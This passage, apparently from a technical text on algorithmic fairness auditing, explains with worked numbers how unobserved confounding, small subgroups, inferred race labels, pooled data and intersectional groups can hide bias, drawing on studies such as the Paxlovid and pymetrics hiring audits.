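Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a more formal method for decisions about who gets a treatment. They ask whether patients who would die without the treatment are equally likely to get it in every group. They point out that similar overall treatment rates can hide unfairness if one group has more need. But once a patient has been treated, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

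They solve this by training one model on records from before the treatment existed, to estimate each patient's risk of dying without it. They train another on later records to estimate each patient's chance of getting the treatment. To combine the two models, they assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same untreated risk in both periods.

The estimates can limit how many of the patients who needed treatment could have received it, even though they don't show which patients doctors chose. In Byun and colleagues' example, 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 50. Those 50 could include anywhere from none to all 10 of the patients who would have survived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed it, or 44% to 56%. If two groups both had these figures, an auditor would find equal treatment rates, but the rates among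 patients who needed treatment could still differ by up to about 11 points.

The limits are often much wider. If 30% of patients would die untreated and doctors treat 30%, they might have treated all of the patients who needed it or none of them. Recorded characteristics can narrow the limits. Suppose half of these patients are old, with a 50% risk of death if untreated and a 10% treatment rate, and half are young, with a 10% risk and a 50% treatment rate. Among 100 old and 100 young patients, 60 would die untreated. Doctors treated only 10 old patients, and only 10 young patients needed treatment, so at most 20 of the 60 were treated, which lowers the upper limit from 100% to 33%.

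If the limits are still too wide, auditors can assume that hidden factors have only a limited influence on who gets treated. Byun and colleagues express this with a number, γ (gamma). Among patients with the same records, the treatment rate for those who would survive anyway can be at most γ times the rate for those who would not, and at least 1/γ times that rate. If γ is 1, hidden differences in need have no influence. With *t* for the treatment rate and *r* for the untreated risk, the treatment rate among the needy lies between

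*t* / [*r* + γ(1 − *r*)] and *t* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/γ].

Suppose an audit finds that doctors treat 50% of patients in each of two groups, and that 30% of each group would die untreated. Suppose also that all the patients have the same recorded characteristics. The table shows how large a gap in treatment rates could be hidden among the patients who would die untreated, if one group's rate were at its lower limit and the other's at its upper limit.

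| Assumed γ | Lower limit | Upper limit | Largest hidden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 1.1 | 47% | 53% | 7 points |
| 1.2 | 44% | 57% | 13 points |
| 1.5 | 37% | 65% | 28 points |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The same clean result can therefore rule out almost any gap or none, depending on an assumption the audit does not test.

### The Paxlovid study

Byun and colleagues applied their method to Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, using an American database of more than 7 million people who had tested positive. They studied eligible patients who were not in the hospital. Without an assumption about γ, the limits were useless, because the patients who received the drug outnumbered the few who would have died without it.

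Under one assumption, the researchers found that doctors were less likely to give Paxlovid to Black patients who would die without it than to white patients in the same position. This held for any γ up to 1.11, where γ measures how much a hidden factor affects a patient's chance of treatment. The gap between Black and Asian patients held up to 1.21. For comparison, the effect of diabetes, a recorded factor, corresponded to a γ of 1.09. The researchers concluded that the racial gaps were real unless some hidden factor had more influence than diabetes.

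Diabetes is a major risk factor for severe COVID-19, but it had only a small effect on who got the drug (1.09). A hidden factor would need only slightly more influence than diabetes to account for the gap between Black and white patients. One candidate is how soon patients sought care, since they have to start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms. The assumption of stable risk is also questionable, because the Omicron variant was spreading rapidly when the drug became available in the United States in December 2021.

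### Choosing the assumed strength

Byun and colleagues say that γ "is an assumption, not something we can estimate from data." The effect and prevalence of the unrecorded variable in the loan example must also be assumed. A benchmark such as diabetes helps people judge whether an assumption is plausible, but unrecorded factors may have stronger effects than recorded ones. Hospitals and banks record what they need for treatment, billing or lending, and have little reason to record everything that could hide a bias.

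Auditors can also choose a strength that gives the answer they want. In the example with 50% treatment rates, a hospital that assumed a γ of 1.1 could report that any hidden gap was no larger than 7 points, while a critic who assumed 1.5 could say that it might be 28, and both would have calculated correctly. Auditors should therefore explain their choice and show the results for a range of values, so that readers can find the figure for the strength they consider realistic.

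Auditors can sometimes measure the missing variable in a small sample instead of relying on judgment. In the loan example, they could pick 200 applicants at random from each group and check their full files to see who was strongly qualified. On average, they would find 100 strongly qualified applicants in group A and 150 in group B. Combining these 400 files with the approval decisions would give an estimated hidden gap of about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14.

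## Small groups and rare outcomes in the audit data

The hospital's staff audited 10,000 patients, but a true positive rate depends only on people who are ill, and the smaller group contained just 20 of them. The number is so low because 5% of the patients belong to the smaller group and 4% of each group are ill. Together, these shares mean that only 0.2% of the records can be used to measure how well the model detects illness in the smaller group. If the group were half as large and the illness half as common, there would be 5 such patients.

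### Why the hospital's audit found nothing

On average, the model misses 4 of the smaller group's 20 ill patients. At the larger group's rate, it would miss 2. The staff had to detect this difference of 2 patients, which chance alone can easily produce. In about one audit in five, the model would by chance miss no more than 2 of the 20, and the smaller group would look at least as well served as the larger one.

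The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For the gap between the two true positive rates, it is

√[(0.9 × 0.1) / 380 + (0.8 × 0.2) / 20] ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 20 ill patients in the smaller group, so adding patients from the larger group would hardly help. At the usual 5% level, an observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 18 points here. The true gap is 10 points, so the staff would detect it only if chance raised the observed gap to about 18 points or more, which happens about 20% of the time. The few audits that detected the gap would also overestimate it.

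That 20% is approximate, because the formula works best with larger samples. Suppose the larger group's observed rate is exactly 90%. A test that pools the two groups to estimate the standard error then gives a significant result if the smaller group has at least 5 misses, which happens 37% of the time. A test that uses each group's own rate requires at least 7 misses, which happens only 9% of the time. *FairTree* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 500 people, one test kept its high power when the smaller group had only 100 members, while another had low power at every group size. Auditors should choose their test with care, but no test with a 5% false alarm rate could reach 80% power with the hospital's 20 patients.

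The table shows the effect of increasing the smaller group's sample while keeping the larger group's sample the same. The last column gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Ill patients in the smaller group | People in the smaller group | Standard error | Power to detect the 10-point gap | Minimum detectable difference |
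|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 9.1 points | 20% | 31 points |
| 50 | 1,250 | 5.9 points | 40% | 18 points |
| 100 | 2,500 | 4.3 points | 65% | 12 points |
| 154 | 3,850 | 3.6 points | 80% | 10 points |
| 300 | 7,500 | 2.8 points | 95% | 8 points |

With 20 ill patients, the model could miss 4 in 10 of them instead of 1 in 10 and still pass one audit in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real gap, the staff would need about 154 ill patients, or 3,850 people in the smaller group. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points, they would need about 1,560 ill patients, or 39,000 people.

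*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model's true positive rate was 85% for a large reference group and 70% for some small ones. The test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when a small group had around 5 people with the outcome, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. The formula used for the hospital gives similar figures of 11%, 43% and 95%.

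### What overall accuracy conceals

The staff could try to get around the shortage by using a measure that includes all 500 people in the smaller group, such as accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. If the model correctly leaves 95% of healthy patients unflagged in both groups, its accuracy is 94.8% in the larger group (4% × 90% + 96% × 95%) and 94.4% in the smaller one.

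The difference in accuracy is only 0.4 points because 96% of the patients are healthy, and the model is equally accurate for healthy patients in both groups. A model that never flagged anyone would be 96% accurate in both groups, which is better than the real model, but it would miss every ill patient. With more data, the staff could estimate accuracy more precisely, but they would still learn very little from it about missed illness.

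### How many people an audit needs

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of people an audit needs in total. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is

*n* = 7.85 × [σ<sub>1</sub>² / *q* + σ<sub>2</sub>² / (1 − *q*)] / (*d* − *t*)².

*q* is the share of the sample that comes from the first group, *d* is the true gap and *t* is the largest gap the auditors will tolerate, which can be zero. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two numbers are the bell curve values for the chosen significance level and power. Halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed, because the gap is squared.

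The variance σ² depends on the measure. For the share of people flagged, p, it is p × (1 − p). For the true positive rate (TPR), it is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the share of the group who are ill. Dividing by 4% multiplies the variance by 25, so rare outcomes require larger samples. In the hospital, σ² for the TPR is 2.25 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller one.

If the staff kept the current mix of 95% and 5%, they would need about 65,000 patients. Singh and colleagues show that the required number is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its σ. Here, that split is 43% from the larger group and 57% from the smaller, which requires about 9,600 patients. An even split requires about 9,800, so the staff's 10,000 records would have been enough if half of them had come from the smaller group.

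Auditors using the formula must guess how well the model performs before the audit begins. Singh and colleagues suggest basing these guesses on the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study, and treating the formula's result as a rough guide.

Another comparison of measures used a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. Black people made up 7% of the data. The sample sizes below assume the best split between Black and white people.

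| Measure | Gap to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as high earners | 9 points | 855 |
| True positive rate | 11 points | 1,379 |
| Positive predictive value | 6 points | 4,364 |
| True negative rate (the share of low earners not flagged) | 3 points | 6,540 |

The measures at the bottom need the most people mainly because their gaps are smaller. The top two make a fairer comparison. The true positive rate needs 1.6 times as many people as the other, even though its gap is larger, and would need more than twice as many if the gaps were equal. The difference is far greater when the outcome is rare. In the hospital, a few hundred people would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the share flagged.

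### When no result could show bias

Some groups are so small that even the worst possible result would not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum group size for models that accept or reject people. If a model rejects 90% of people overall and every member of a group, auditors can conclude that the group is at a disadvantage only if it has at least 35 members.

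If each member of a group has a 90% chance of rejection, the chance that the model rejects all 35 is 0.9 to the power 35, or 2.503%. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% in each direction, so by this calculation the group would need a 36th member. But the researchers use a Bayesian test that starts by treating all rejection rates as equally likely, which for a group with no acceptances has the same effect as adding one more rejection. The figure to compare with 2.5% is then 0.9 to the power 36, or 2.25%.

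The same calculation gives the limit for other rejection rates, if the rate for everyone else is known precisely.

| Share of everyone rejected | Smallest group that could show a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

Hiring tools often reject nearly everyone, which makes bias against a small group hard to detect. If a tool rejects 90% of applicants overall and all 20 from one group, an auditor can't call the difference statistically significant, because a tool that rejected every group at the same 90% rate would still reject all 20 about 12% of the time by chance.

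A group that just reaches the limit is still much too small for a useful audit. Suppose a tool accepts 10% of applicants overall but only 5% from a group of 35. The auditors will detect the gap only if the tool rejects all 35, which has a 17% chance of happening.

Ferrara and colleagues also warn against using the usual formula for confidence intervals in tiny groups. For a group of two people in their data, the formula put the gap in acceptance rates between −20.4 and −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. When a model gives everyone in a group the same answer, there is no variation in the data, so the formula treats the group's rate as almost certain. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same data, produced the same interval. The Bayesian method gave a more realistic range of −19 to +49 points. In a group of 1,522 people, all three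 methods gave nearly the same interval.

### How quickly groups shrink

Even in large datasets, groups get small quickly when people are divided by several attributes at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by sex, age and race produced 32 groups, nearly half of them with fewer than 25 people.

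Roy and colleagues also had small groups in their simulated test data. They divided the patients in 18 ways, such as by race, by income, or by race and insurance together. This produced 78 groups with a median size of 308 patients. Fifty-four groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

The diseases in this simulation affected between 17% and 38% of patients. At those rates, a group of 308 patients would include 52 to 117 who were ill, fewer than the 154 the hospital needs. A group of 30 would include 5 to 11. If the illness were as rare as the one at the hospital, even the group of 308 would include only 12 ill patients.

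Because of these differences in size, a list of significant results can rank problems in the wrong order. The largest gap in error rates between racial groups averaged 27.4 points and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap between people with and without reliable access to food was 18.5 points but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about 9 ill patients, while the smaller of the two food groups had 123.

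### Missing and inferred group labels

All these calculations assume that the auditors know each person's group. If they leave out people whose group is unrecorded, they lose data, and the rest may be unrepresentative. In the Stanford hospital records used in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), a small group of patients whose race was unknown had an elevated death rate, possibly because staff find it harder to ask very sick patients about their race. Dropping these patients from an audit would underrepresent severe cases and could make the measured gap too large or too small.

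Auditors can instead infer the missing labels. A common method for race, BISG, uses a person's surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial or ethnic categories. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes how LinkedIn uses BISG and notes that errors in the method can affect the estimated gap.

Those errors distort audit results most for small groups. Suppose the hospital has to infer everyone's group, and its method correctly labels 80% of the smaller group but mislabels 5% of the larger group as belonging to it. The group labeled "smaller" contains 400 real members and 475 people from the larger group. If the errors are unrelated to illness or to the model's predictions, the true positive rate under that label is about 85%, and the 10-point gap shrinks to 4.5 points. Although the labeled group has 35 ill patients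 instead of 20, the power to detect a gap falls from about 20% to 11%.

Auditors could count only people whose group they can infer with high confidence. This makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer people. People with distinctive surnames or in segregated neighborhoods are easier to classify, and they may differ from the rest of their group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites research in which the measured disparity depended heavily on the confidence cutoff. It also cites evidence that using the BISG probabilities directly often understates disparities, because the errors are correlated with the outcome.

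The best remedy is to ask people directly, at least in a sample large enough to measure how often the inferred labels are wrong. If the labels exist only in a separate dataset, auditors can calculate the range of gaps consistent with both datasets. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops this approach. A wide range means that the two datasets are not enough to estimate the gap precisely.

### Collecting more of the right cases

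The most reliable way to audit a small group is to find more of its members. An audit of true positive rates needs only ill patients, so the hospital could search several years of records for patients from the smaller group who had the illness and run the model on those records. It would then need about 154 records instead of 3,850. The patients in the older records must resemble current patients, and the records may omit ill people whom the hospital never diagnosed.

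Copying existing records is no substitute for new ones, although developers sometimes do this when they train a model on imbalanced data. If the staff included each of the smaller group's records eight times, a standard test would treat 20 ill patients as 160 and flag a perfectly fair model at least a quarter of the time, instead of 5%.

### Balanced subsets

Auditors sometimes test a model on a balanced subset, which has equal numbers of ill and healthy people, or equal numbers from each group. If they create it by discarding records, they make the shortage worse. With 20 ill patients from each group, the power of the hospital's audit would fall from about 20% to about 15%, because the staff would have discarded the records of 360 ill patients from the larger group and added none from the smaller group.

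A balanced subset also changes some of the measures. The table compares the hospital's full records with a subset in which half of each group is ill.

| Measure | Full records: larger group | Full records: smaller group | Balanced: larger group | Balanced: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 43% | 40% | 95% | 94% |

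The true positive rate stays the same because it is calculated only from ill people. Accuracy now shows a gap of 5 points, which makes it more useful for spotting missed illness. But the positive predictive value is badly misleading. A doctor who relied on it would expect 95% of flagged patients to be ill, but in the real hospital only 43% are.

To recover the real figures, the auditors have to reweight the results so that ill patients again count for 4% of each group and healthy patients for 96%. In this subset, that means counting each healthy patient 24 times as much as each ill one. The auditors therefore need to know how common the illness is in each group, and they can't learn that from a balanced subset.

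The same problem arises when a condition is naturally more common in some groups than in others. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model for detecting enlarged hearts ranged from 61% to 92% across patient groups. The share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy. But the true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98%, which prevalence alone can't explain.

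Balance can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. Herlihy and colleagues tested speech recognition on 4,282 recordings, with equal numbers from Black and white speakers, but the recordings came from only 105 people. Recordings of the same person tend to produce similar errors, so the number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings when comparing results by race.

### Estimates that borrow strength

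If auditors can't find more people, they can use information from other groups. A simple method, called empirical Bayes, pulls each group's measured rate toward the average for all groups, and pulls hardest on the rates that are least certain. The group keeps only a fraction of its measured difference from the average:

*b*² / (*b*² + *s*²),

where *b* is how much the true rates typically vary between groups and *s* is the standard error of this group's rate.

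Herlihy and colleagues compared several methods of this kind on the diabetes data, where they could check each estimate against a much larger set of records. Empirical Bayes was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer. So was their own method, a regression that also uses each group's age, sex, race and medical history.

These methods are more accurate on average, but they can hide the bias that an audit is looking for. Suppose true positive rates typically vary by 5 points between groups, and the hospital measures a rate of 80% in the smaller group with a standard error of 9 points. The method keeps 25 / (25 + 81), or 24%, of the measured gap between the group and the average. If the average is 90%, the method reports a gap of about 2.4 points, although the real gap is 10. For most groups of 20 patients, a measured 10-point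 gap would be mostly noise, but this group is an exception.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a paper on school assessments, proposes a method that borrows more when areas are alike and less when they differ. This is a sensible improvement, but 20 ill patients provide little evidence of whether their group differs from the others.

Borrowing also can't replace much missing data. Herlihy and colleagues' regression made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower while keeping them reliable. Auditors would need about 56% more people to get a 20% improvement, so at best the hospital's 20 ill patients would give an estimate as precise as one from about 31. Another method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. In the diabetes data, the researchers found no significant differences in how often the model missed patients from different groups. They correctly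 concluded that their samples were too small to settle the question, not that the model served all groups equally.

### Merging or dropping small groups

Auditors often merge small groups into a category such as "other", or leave them out. Merging provides more cases, but the result describes only the combined category, whose members may have little in common. Suppose a model catches 90% of ill patients in a hospital's larger group, 80% in one small group and 100% in another. If the two small groups have equal numbers of ill patients, their merged rate is 90%, the same as in the larger group.

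Leaving a group out avoids a misleading number but can make people forget that the group exists. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which studies decisions about hospital admission, omits Native American patients because there were too few of them, and patients labeled "Other" because the label is too vague. The paper discloses both omissions, so readers can see whom the results don't cover. New York City's rules for hiring tools also let auditors leave very small categories out of the main comparison.

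*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors treat a group that is too small to test as unresolved, and look for other evidence if they have reason to suspect harm. They can examine which inputs the model uses, how a person's group might affect those inputs, and how the organization has treated the group in the past. The hospital's staff could also review the 20 ill patients' files one by one. If the model missed four of these patients because their records lacked the same blood test, that fault would be worth fixing whatever the P value.

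## Bias that disappears when data are pooled

Auditors who are short of cases often pool records from several jobs, hospitals or years. Pooling gives them a larger sample, but it can make opposite biases cancel out. Suppose a company uses a model to screen applicants for two jobs, and 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for each. The table shows the share of applicants that the model selects.

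| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Job 2 | 40% | 60% |
| Both jobs together | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who looks only at the bottom row will report no bias. But someone from group B who applies for job 1 has a 40% chance instead of 60%, and B's better results in job 2 don't help that person. The audit has plenty of cases, and its records include the column that would reveal the problem, the job each person applied for.

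In the loan example, group B's better qualifications hid the bias against it, but pooling can hide bias even when the groups are equally qualified. Real hiring data can contain both effects, because different groups often apply for different jobs.

### The four-fifths rule

In American hiring, the usual test is the four-fifths rule. Auditors divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get its impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method puts the group at a substantial disadvantage. Group B's ratio in job 1 is 40/60, or 0.67, which fails the test, but its ratio is 1 when the data are pooled.

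The rule is crude because it depends only on the ratio of selection rates, not the gap between them. Rates of 90% and 75% pass, with a ratio of 0.83 and a gap of 15 percentage points, while rates of 5% and 3.5% fail, with a ratio of 0.70 and a gap of only 1.5 points. A low ratio can also be due to chance when there are few applicants, so auditors normally check that the difference is statistically significant. Even then, adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the method measures something the job requires.

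The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that this opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still be liable for adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its own interpretation of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, and that rule would not bind other agencies. Auditors can still use the ratio to compare groups, whatever its legal status.

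### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed how much bias pooling can conceal in practice. The study used records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

Applicants to these positions play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. The others have little chance of reaching a human reviewer, since the average position receives 2,404 applications.

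Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published an analysis in which they pooled all the applications, whatever the position or employer, and found no difference in selection rates large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues did the same and also found no such difference. The model recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Then they tested each position separately. In the table, a position has adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

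| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

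Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact on them, about a quarter of all their applications. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group, 11,513 more of these applications would have passed. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, about five times the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants.

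The shortfall averages 7.5 points over all Black applicants' submissions, which is already more than the pooled gap. The comparison is rough, because the most selected group in a position is not always white. But it suggests that something in the other positions offset part of the shortfall. Black applicants may have done better than white applicants in some of them, or may have applied more often to positions with high overall recommendation rates. The published totals don't show which of these happened.

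Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, illustrates how pooling can hide bias with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, notes that the researchers don't dispute pymetrics' arithmetic, only its decision to pool the data. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

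The result is more surprising because pymetrics said it tested its models against the four-fifths rule before deployment and retrained them if necessary. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined this claim in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. Bommasani and colleagues report that outside researchers funded by the company confirmed it for the seven models they inspected. A likely explanation is that the job applicants differed from the people in the data pymetrics used for its tests. If so, pymetrics was right to check each model separately, but those checks were not enough.

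### What the hiring records leave out

About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, in some cases because their employer did not let pymetrics ask for it. The researchers left these people out instead of guessing their race. They also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. As a result, they could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, leaving 974 untested.

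Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing records made them underestimate total adverse impact. That is reasonable for the number of positions and people affected, since complete records could only add positions to test and applicants to count. It is less clear that the 10.6% figure is an underestimate. Employers that collect data on race may take more care to avoid bias than those that don't, or they may be larger, so the share among the untested positions could be higher or lower.

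The researchers also had no independent measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether the models had wrongly rejected good applicants, or whether another model would have served the employers equally well with less adverse impact. The bias they found was a difference in results between groups, which the four-fifths rule measures. Since these were game-based tests from one company, the percentages may not apply to tools that read résumés.

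### Chance findings among many positions

Before any correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. With hundreds of positions tested, some of these differences could be due to chance, but most could not. If none of the models had been biased, the significance test alone would have flagged about 2.5% of the positions, or 19. The true number of false alarms could be higher, because the test compares Black applicants with whichever group did best in that position, and that group will sometimes have done best by luck. With four equally large groups, this would raise the false alarm rate to about 6%, or just under 50 positions.

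To remove chance findings, the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which works in three steps.

1. Sort the P values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each a threshold that depends on its place in the list. With 772 tests and a 5% limit, the threshold for the smallest P value is 0.05/772, or about 0.00006. The hundredth smallest has a threshold 100 times higher, about 0.006.
3. Find the last P value in the list that is below its threshold, and count it and all the smaller ones as significant.

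The correction is meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the significant results on average. It reduced the 136 positions to 82, of which about four would be false alarms at that rate. Holding every P value to the strictest threshold, 0.00006, would have missed many more real gaps.

The results for Hispanic applicants are further evidence that chance was not responsible. They submitted about 133,000 applications, compared with 155,000 from Black applicants, so chance should have affected both groups about equally. Yet after the correction, only 6 positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants.

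Some of the 54 positions that the correction removed probably had real gaps but too few applicants to prove it. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcing the law, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. An investigator who picks one position for good reason before seeing the results runs only one test and doesn't need the correction.

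### Groups that overlap

Pooling can hide a bias even when an auditor examines a single job. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that selects all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. If there are equally many people of each race and sex, the rule selects the same share of Black and white people, and the same share of men and women, so an audit that compares selection rates by race and by sex separately finds no bias.

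| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule selects half of Black people and half of white people, and half of men and half of women. Separate audits by race and by sex would find no bias, although no Black woman can pass. This is an extreme version of the two-job example, with sex in place of the job. To find the bias, the auditor has to look at the combinations of race and sex in the table.

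No employer would adopt such a rule, but Kearns and colleagues found milder versions of the problem in ordinary models they trained on real data. In the pymetrics records, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their combination of race and sex, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of this increase may arise because the auditor compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate, and that rate tends to be higher when there are more groups. An audit by sex alone would have missed nearly all of this adverse impact, since only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women.

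### A definition that covers many subgroups

Kearns and colleagues propose that auditors choose a large collection of subgroups in advance, such as every combination of race, sex and age band, and require the model to treat all of them similarly. For selection rates, they use two numbers for each subgroup *g*:

- α(*g*) is the subgroup's share of the population.
- β(*g*) is the difference between the subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate.

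A model is fair under this definition if α(*g*) × β(*g*) is at most γ, a limit the auditors choose, for every subgroup in the collection. In the example above, Black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. In a population of 1,000, the rule selects none of the 250 Black women. At the overall rate, it would have selected 125 of them, which is 12.5% of the population.

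The definition also applies to error rates, with a different α. For false positives, α is the share of the population who belong to the subgroup and do not have the outcome. For missed cases, it is the share who belong to the subgroup and do have it.

Auditors can't check every possible subgroup. As Kearns and colleagues point out, the people a model gets wrong are a subgroup, and every imperfect model performs very badly on that subgroup. Auditors therefore need to limit the audit to groups they can describe simply using protected attributes. The amount of data they need then grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of subgroups grows much faster.

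### How weighting by size overlooks small groups

Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap by the group's size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate reliably. But this means a small group can suffer a very large gap without breaking the limit. If the limit, γ, is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never break it, because the gap can't exceed 100 percentage points.

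The hospital's smaller group would have no protection. Its 20 ill patients are 0.2% of the 10,000 patients in the audit. If the model missed all of them, the overall true positive rate would be 85.5%. The group's share multiplied by the gap between its rate and the overall rate would be 0.002 × 0.855, or 0.0017, so the model would still count as fair under a limit of 0.01.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that multiplying a group's gap from the overall figure by its share of the records lowers the standard for the groups that most need protection, since disadvantaged groups are often small or underrepresented in the data. They add that it can discourage auditors from collecting more data. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a group but 85% of people overall, and the group makes up 1% of the records. The gap of 0.70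 multiplied by the share of 0.01 is 0.007. If the auditors collect more records from the group until it makes up 20%, and the overall figure stays the same, the product rises to 0.14. The same model now fails a limit of 0.01 that it passed before.

Auditors could avoid that incentive by using the group's share of the real population instead of its share of the records, but they would still give small groups less protection. The size-weighted measure is useful for finding the gaps that affect the most people. For a group too small to measure, though, it gives a result of "fair" when the auditors don't know whether the model is fair.

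### Why the search is hard

With a few protected attributes, a computer can easily check every combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, but 30 produce more than a billion, so auditors then need a method that finds the worst subgroups without checking them all.

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for mistreated subgroups is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the model's decisions from people's protected attributes. If the model treats every subgroup alike, these attributes don't help predict its decisions. If it selects only Black men and white women, anyone who knows an applicant's race and sex can predict the decision perfectly. Real cases fall in between. The auditor has to find the simple rule that predicts the decisions best, even though no rule predicts them well. Computer scientists have shown that, under standard assumptions, no fast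 method can do this for every possible dataset, so no fast method can always find mistreated subgroups, even simple ones such as "Black, female and over 60".

This is a worst-case result. Many everyday machine learning methods also lack worst-case guarantees, and they usually work. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search a dataset about crime in American communities, which had 18 protected attributes. The method worked well enough to find unfair subgroups and help train fairer models.

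But a search that isn't guaranteed to find bias can't show that there is none. Linear regression fails on the example that introduced the problem. Race and sex together predict the decision perfectly, but neither predicts it alone, so a regression on those two columns finds no pattern. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to suspect the combination first and add a column for it.

### A search that splits the data step by step

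The method in *FairTree* looks for groups in which a model's predictions are less accurate. The auditor doesn't have to define the groups or decide at what age "old" begins. The faster version works as follows.

1. Calculate the model's error for each person, which is the prediction minus the true value.
2. Sort the people by one attribute, such as age. Go through the list and keep a running total of how far each error is from the average error.
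3. Check how far the total drifts from zero. If the errors have nothing to do with age, it wanders but stays fairly close. If the model gives older people scores that are too low, it drifts steadily in one direction and then comes back.
4. If the drift is larger than chance would explain, split the people into two groups at the age where the total was furthest from zero. Then repeat the process within each group.

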